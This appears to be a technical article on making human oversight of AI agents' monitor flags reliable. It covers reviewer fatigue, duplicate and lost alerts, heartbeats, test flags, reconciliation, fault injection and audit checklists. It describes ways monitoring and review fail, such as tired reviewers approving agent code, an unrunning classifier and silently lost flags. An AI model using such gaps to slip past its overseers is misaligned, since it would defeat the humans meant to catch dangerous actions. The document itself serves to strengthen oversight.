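Counting minutes leaves out fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models it with 125 invented coding-agent actions, which its author labelled as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A guard program gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then gets worse. After ℓ reviews, the chance that she judges correctly is

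r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A guard that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through, while one that escalates too much tires the reviewer, who then approves them. In the simulation, the safest escalation rate was below full escalation at every capacity tested.

| Reviewer's capacity C | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
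|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewers took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by the author's labels, so a company whose monitor flags 1 action in 1,000 can't use the percentages as targets. The formula also doesn't account for rest.

It can still give a rough estimate of the harm from duplicates. Assume that three reviewers share the day's 200 flags in equal shifts, each starting fresh with a capacity of 50. If 1 percent of notifications are duplicates, and each duplicate tires a reviewer as much as a new flag, the extra load causes about 0.6 more wrong decisions a day. About 11 of those wrong decisions a year would involve severe flags, well below the 36 or 37 severe flags the company would lose if the same fault dropped notifications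 instead of repeating them.

Evidence from real people is less reassuring. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians, whose record system showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care over three and a half years. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year. Each five-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a 10 percent drop in the rate at which clinicians accepted reminders. The number of patients they saw made no difference to that rate.

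If this relationship held for flags, a 1 percent share of duplicates would reduce reviewers' responses by about 2 percent. That reduction would leave about 75 severe flags a year unanswered, twice as many as the company would save by re-sending.

This is probably an overestimate. The study was observational, and clinicians who get many repeats may differ in other ways. They may have been right to dismiss many of the reminders, and a reminder that returns months later differs from a copy that arrives a minute later. But even half the effect would cancel out the benefit of re-sending, so it isn't safe to assume duplicates are harmless when reviewers have to judge each one. A filter that removes nine in ten duplicates would reduce the 75 to about eight.

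### Sending one alert to two people

Sending duplicates to different people may also make an escalation more likely to go unopened. HealthDay, a health news service, reported on a study at a US Veterans Affairs facility where software alerted clinicians to critical scan results. Clinicians left 18 percent of the 1,196 alerts unopened for two weeks. The odds that an alert went unopened were about twice as high when the software alerted two clinicians instead of one.

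The odds that the patient had no timely follow-up after four weeks were also about twice as high, although the margin of error ran from almost no difference to more than three times as high. About 7 percent of opened alerts had no timely follow-up, compared with 10 percent of unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When the radiologist also spoke to the clinician, the odds of no timely follow-up were about an eighth as high.

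The study can't show that alerting a second clinician caused the problem, because the software may have alerted two mainly when a patient's care was already split between them. Still, the researchers' first recommendation was that every institution decide who is responsible for following up. In an escalation pipeline, when a page goes to both the on-call reviewer and the deputy, both screens should show who now owns the flag.

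### Fatigue in security teams and code review

Security teams have the most experience with large numbers of automated alerts, but most of the evidence about them concerns volume, not duplicates. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, reports that two-thirds of teams can't keep up and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports a lower uninvestigated share, 28 percent, from a survey of 250 security professionals for Prophet Security. Sixty percent of respondents said an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident.

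It is less certain whether tired analysts also make worse decisions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 publications, cites analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports as evidence that they do. It also cites one large operation where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. People who see so few real attacks have good reason to expect the next alert to be false.

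A closer parallel comes from people who review AI agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

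Some users stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had given up checking the details of permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Removing duplicates would only partly have helped these people, because they faced too many different requests.

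### Which duplicates need engineering

The safe order is to record, then notify, then mark, which produces about seven crash duplicates a year in the running example. An "already open" label is enough for those. Cutting the time spent on each duplicate from five minutes to ten seconds also makes re-sending worthwhile more often. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the first copy was lost, another copy is worth sending when missing the flag would be worse than losing 90 seconds. With five-minute duplicates, that threshold is 45 minutes.

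Duplicate alerts that ring a phone at night need a filter, because the reviewer can't read a label marking the alert as a duplicate until the call has woken her. A filter is also needed when a fault repeats every alert, such as when notifiers lose contact with each other or a relay never records successful deliveries. In PagerDuty's 2025 outage, 18 of 19 high-urgency pages were about webhooks, and they hid the more serious fault.

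A paging service can remove most of the duplicates caused by a network split, because notifiers that can't reach one another may all still reach the service. If three notifiers send PagerDuty the same deduplication key, it opens one incident when they share an integration (its connection for receiving events), but three when each notifier has its own.

Pages triggered by reminders, second monitors or similar actions need clear labels, such as "nobody has taken this flag", "another monitor flagged this action" or "same agent, new action". The "already open" label should include the owner's name and the time she acknowledged the flag. It must disappear when her acknowledgement lapses, or the deputy will dismiss the next page, believing somebody is dealing with it.

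## Finding silent losses and testing the pipeline

A reviewer who gets no alerts can't tell whether the agents are behaving well or the pipeline has stopped, so the company needs separate checks. FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had no such check on 14 August 2003, the day of the largest blackout in North American history.

### FirstEnergy's frozen alarms

FirstEnergy's control room relied on software that sounded an alarm when a power line or other equipment changed state. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event. It kept running but produced no output, and new data overflowed its buffers. The rest of the system still collected correct readings, so operators could have found problems by searching their screens, but they didn't know they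 needed to.

At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its software moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08. The start-up checks showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen.

Each server failure had automatically paged only the IT staff, who didn't tell the operators. The IT staff didn't know that the alarms had stopped until an operator told them at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm. By then three high-voltage lines had touched trees and shut down. An operator had also dismissed a neighbouring company's report of a line fault that FirstEnergy's own system hadn't shown. The blackout cut off power to 50 million people, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout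 bug* (2004). An alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force pointed out, but FirstEnergy's was not.

### Heartbeats, test flags and reconciliation

A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence raises an alarm. The relay could send one every minute to a checker on another machine, which would page an engineer after three minutes of silence. The heartbeat has to come from the loop that does the work. FirstEnergy's restarted alarm program passed a check for running processes, and it might also have kept sending a heartbeat that ran on a separate timer. The relay should therefore send its heartbeat after finishing a poll. It should include the age of the most overdue row so that the checker can also detect a relay that polls without making progress.

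A test flag checks that messages get through the pipeline, whereas a heartbeat shows only that the pipeline is running. Every five minutes, a test program could take a harmless action that the monitor should flag, such as copying invented customer records to a server the company owns. The action goes through the same monitor, tables, relay and paging service as a real one. This would produce 288 test flags a day, more than the 200 real flags in the running example, so nearly all the test flags should go to a test phone, where a program acknowledges them. Each reviewer can also get one test page a week during working hours, to check that their own phone works. A test flag counts as lost if no acknowledgement arrives within ten minutes. If the monitor marks the test action as clear, the company should count that separately, as a monitoring error.

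Every route into the pipeline needs its own test actions. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, describes a classifier for biological risks that never ran on a system for collecting contractor feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected about 133 million conversations. A setting intended for internal testing had switched off both the blocking and the logs of the classifier's findings. Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations with another model, and a manual check of 62 flagged conversations found no misuse that gave attackers practical help. Sending one test conversation through that system each day could have exposed the gap on the first day.

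Reconciliation compares the records from each stage to find individual losses. It has to compare IDs as well as counts, because if the pipeline loses one flag and repeats another, 200 flags still produce 200 notifications.

```
every 10 minutes, list records more than 10 minutes old:
  actions in the servers' own logs but not in the actions table
  actions with no verdict, no retry due and no outage flag
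  suspicious verdicts with no flag
  open flags with no page row, or no further attempt due
  open flags with no incident at the paging service
  incidents at the paging service with no flag
  flags past their deadline with no acknowledgement
```

The ten-minute allowance prevents false alarms about work still in progress. The sweeper, for example, can take three and a half minutes to give up on a verdict.

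At least one of the records being compared must come from outside the component under test. In Anthropic's case, comparing the classifier's log with the stored conversations would have shown millions without a result. Comparing the log with the classifier's own list of blocked conversations would have shown no discrepancy, because both were empty.

| Fault | Heartbeat | Test flags | Reconciliation |
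|---|---|---|---|
| The relay stops | Detects it in minutes | Detect it | Detects it |
| The relay skips one flag | Misses it | Almost always miss it | Detects it |
| A reviewer's phone number is wrong | Misses it | Detect it only if they go to that phone | Detects missing acknowledgements |
| The monitor never runs on one system | Misses it | Detect it if they start there | Detects it if it has an independent list of actions |
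| The monitor calls a suspicious action clear | Misses it | Detect it only for similar actions | Misses it |

### Where the checker should run

The checker should run on separate infrastructure and send its alarms through a separate channel. Jarmak describes a watchdog that went silent during a fault because it relied on the same data store as the system it monitored. The invented company could put its checker in another cloud account, with its own login, read-only access to the tables, and a different paging provider. The agents' credentials must not work in that account.

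The checker's alarms should go to reviewers as well as engineers. FirstEnergy's pages reached people who could restart a server, but not the operators who relied on its alarms. A reviewer who knows that alerts have stopped can read the flags table directly until an engineer repairs the alert path.

The checker can also fail, so it should send a heartbeat back to the pipeline. If the connection between them breaks, both will raise an alarm, which produces an unnecessary page. Once a month, an engineer should stop the relay's heartbeat on purpose and confirm that a page arrives.

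### What a run of successful test flags proves

Suppose the pipeline loses a fraction p of test flags, each independently of the others. The chance that n test flags in a row all arrive is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If n test flags all arrive, the company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the loss rate is below about 3/n.

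To show that its loss rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 test flags, which takes about 104 days at 288 a day. Even at a loss rate of 1 in 10,000, the company could lose seven real flags a year. If one test flag is lost, the company needs about 47,400 in total, or 165 days, to support the same claim.

These trials should all use the same version of the pipeline. If the company changes its software every week, each version gets 2,016 trials. A week with no losses then shows only that the loss rate is below 1 in 672, which would allow 109 lost flags a year. Frequent test flags are more useful for detecting a complete failure, which they reveal within 15 minutes.

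Some industries set targets too strict for this method to confirm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that target this way would take three billion flight hours without such an error.

GE Energy, which made FirstEnergy's alarm software, told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. By the same rule, this showed only that the fault occurred less than about once in a million hours. More than 100 utilities used the software, and 100 systems together run for 876,000 hours a year, so GE's record was compatible with almost one such failure a year across them.

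### Why unusual flags need their own tests

The fault in GE's software was a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of events. Two processes could write to the same data structure at once, within a window of milliseconds. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Engineers took about eight weeks to find the cause, and reproduced the fault by adding delays to the code while feeding it alarms.

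Test flags rarely expose such faults because they are short, similar and evenly spaced. For example, the relay that stores only the highest row number would skip about 1 test flag in 860,000 at the running example's normal pace, or one every eight years.

Faults that depend on content are just as easy to miss. Suppose 1 real flag in 100 includes a very long file name, and the pipeline loses all of those flags. The company then loses two flags a day, even though every test flag arrives. The 3/n bound applies only to flags that resemble the tests.

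The test program should therefore vary its flags. It can replay old ones, use long names and unusual characters, and occasionally send a burst of 5,000. With ten kinds in rotation, it would take almost three years to reach the 1 in 10,000 bound for each kind. But if the pipeline loses every flag of one kind, the first test of that kind will reveal the loss.

### Breaking the pipeline on purpose

Engineers can find rare faults much sooner by causing them, which is called fault injection. Jarmak recommends writing down, before each test, the fault, the data at risk, the expected recovery and how to measure it. The test should kill a process at a named point in its code, because a kill "about two seconds in" will usually miss a gap that lasts milliseconds. The test program must also confirm that the process died at the intended point, or the trial doesn't count.

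The plan below covers every gap between steps from the crash-point table, along with failures of the services around them.

| Fault to inject | Expected result | Sign of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the process after the verdict, before it records the flag | The sweeper gets another verdict, and one alert arrives a minute or so late | No alert |
| Kill the relay after it claims a row, before it sends | The row comes due again after 30 seconds, and one alert arrives | No alert |
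| Kill the relay after the paging service accepts, before it marks the row as sent | The relay sends a second copy with the same key, and the phone rings once | No second copy, or two rings |
| Drop the paging service's confirmations, or delay them past the retry | Retries continue at growing intervals under one incident | The relay gives up, or each retry opens an incident |
| Fill the database's disk | After two seconds the sender writes to its local file and sends the alert; later the database has one row per flag | The sender waits indefinitely |
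| Switch to the database's replica | Every confirmed flag is there, and some alerts may repeat | A confirmed flag is missing |
| Make the paging provider return errors | The pipeline switches immediately to the second provider | Every retry goes to the first provider |
| Make the provider accept pages and discard them | The deputy gets a page when the ten-minute deadline passes | The flag counts as delivered and nobody else gets a page |
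| Expire the duplicate filter's memory, then resend a copy of an open flag | An extra alert arrives, labelled "already open" | The filter discards messages that it can't check |

The full-disk test would expose a gap in the relay loop shown earlier. The relay updates a row before it sends the message, so the relay can't page anyone about flags already in the outbox while the disk is full. If the relay can read the table but not write to it, it should send anyway and track its attempts in memory. The flags would then go out, although a crash could cause duplicates.

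Some tests should fail, such as one that turns off the retry process and kills the relay before it sends a flag. The flag must then be lost. Jarmak recommends such a control because, without it, a faulty test that passes can be mistaken for evidence that the system is reliable. If the flag arrives anyway, the test program may have killed the relay too late or given the restarted relay information that it wouldn't have in production.

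One successful recovery is weak evidence. Jarmak cites a benchmark of three data-processing systems in which the effect of a failure changed when the testers injected it repeatedly. In Jarmak's demonstration, a recovered workflow passed all 13 checks, but the test covered only one kill under one configuration. The company should repeat each fault several times in a row and rerun the plan after every major change. It should also restart the pipeline on a new version while flags are open, because restarting the same version doesn't show whether new code can read old records.

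Rabanser and colleagues measure an AI agent's robustness as its success rate under injected faults divided by its normal success rate. A score of 0.95 might be good enough for many jobs, but for recorded flags the ratio should be exactly 1 once the fault has ended.

The company can run the plan first on a copy of the pipeline, then run selected faults in production during working hours, after warning the reviewers. Staff also learn from this how long repairs take. At 15:42, FirstEnergy's staff considered a full restart, the only way to clear the fault, but decided against it, partly because they worried about how long it might take.

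### Checking every order of events

Fault injection covers only the sequences an engineer thinks to try, while model checking covers every possible sequence in a simplified description of the system. An engineer describes the steps each component can take, including crashes, and a program explores every state those steps can produce. Even in a tiny model, two flags with three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and adding one crash at any of seven points gives 140 sequences.

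The program checks that an invariant, a condition that should always be true, holds in each state. A useful invariant for this pipeline is:

```
for every recorded flag:
  a named person has closed it,
  or a relay can still select its page row
```

The model of the relay that remembers only the highest row number needs just two flags to reach a state in which one flag is recorded and open but the relay will never select it. The program reports the violation and lists the steps that led to it, however unlikely their timing, while test flags might take eight years to expose the same fault.

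Model checking examines a description of the system, not the running code. It would have found GE's race condition only if the model had included the shared data structure, and it can't detect a disk drive that falsely reports a successful write. GE's Mike Unum told The Register that more testing might not have revealed the fault. Peter Neumann of SRI International blamed the makers of critical systems for ignoring academic research on robust software. Both could be right, since more testing of the same kind would probably have missed a fault that depended on milliseconds. The outbox and relay are small enough to describe in a page or two, so a company can reasonably use model checking alongside fault injection.

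### Testing the reviewers

An alert that arrives can still fail if the reviewer makes the wrong decision. Reid and colleagues recommend adding synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses to the reviewers' normal work, and measuring how many they catch. The correct answer for a replay may be unclear, so someone should first judge it with plenty of time. The company can then compare that judgment with the decisions reviewers make under a normal workload.

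Pistillo and colleagues give two precedents from US regulation. Airport security staff see fictitious weapons projected onto their live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but withholds. The researchers found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI companies' flags. Anthropic has said that it didn't extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

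*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many flagged attacks reach a person after later filtering. The difference could be large. If monitors flag 90 percent of attacks, the filters pass on 80 percent of those, and reviewers act on 90 percent of what they see, the company catches only about 65 percent of attacks.

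Two seeded flags a week, at five minutes each, take less than nine hours of reviewers' time a year, but they give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If reviewers miss 10 of the year's 104, the true rate is probably between 5 and 17 percent. The rate for real flags could be higher, because people act differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues warn.

The greater drawback is that reviewers who have seen many tests may trust alerts less and assume that a real one is another test. Two seeded flags a week would make up about 3 percent of the severe flags in the running example, too few to justify that assumption. Reviewers should know that the tests exist but not which flags they are, and should be told immediately after deciding. Each test should use a dedicated agent account, so that revoking its access does no harm. If a company punishes individual mistakes, reviewers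 have a reason to hunt for the tests, which would make the results less useful.

### A checklist for an outside assessor

An outside assessor, such as an auditor or regulator, should agree with the company on the evidence and the thresholds before the assessment begins. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment of frontier AI companies so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted and one planned check was dropped midway. If a company withholds the evidence for an item, the assessor should fail that item.

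The thresholds below suit the invented company. The items on coverage, delay and seeded attacks follow GovAI's recommendations for what companies should report.

| Evidence to request | Threshold | Answer that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in each type of deployment, from a source independent of the monitor, matched to verdicts | A verdict on every action within a day, and before any irreversible action runs | "We count the actions that the monitor saw" |
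| A live query for open flags with no further attempt due | No results | Nobody has run this query before |
| The test-flag log for every route into the pipeline | No unexplained loss in the last 30,000 | The tests end when the paging service accepts the message |
| Fault-injection results, with software versions and settings | Every expected result, repeated after each major change | There was no control, or the control passed |
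| Times from action to flag, flag to acknowledgement, and acknowledgement to decision | 99 percent of severe flags acknowledged within an hour | The company gives only an average |
| The share of seeded attacks that reach a reviewer, and the share of those that reviewers act on | At least 90 percent for each | The company measures only the monitor |
| The checker's location, logins and alarm channel | A page within ten minutes of the relay stopping | The checker shares the pipeline's database or paging provider |
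| Settings for disk writes, message expiry and failed messages | No confirmation before data is on disk, and a named owner for every queue of failed messages | "Our queue is exactly-once" |

The 90 percent figures mean little if the seeded attacks are easy to spot, so the assessor should read a sample and compare it with real incidents.

The assessor should also see at least one test live. They can, without notice, have an engineer stop the relay and measure how long it takes for someone outside the room to get a page. Then they can ask how many flags the company lost in the past year. An answer of "none" should count as a fail unless the company can produce the reconciliation records that support it.
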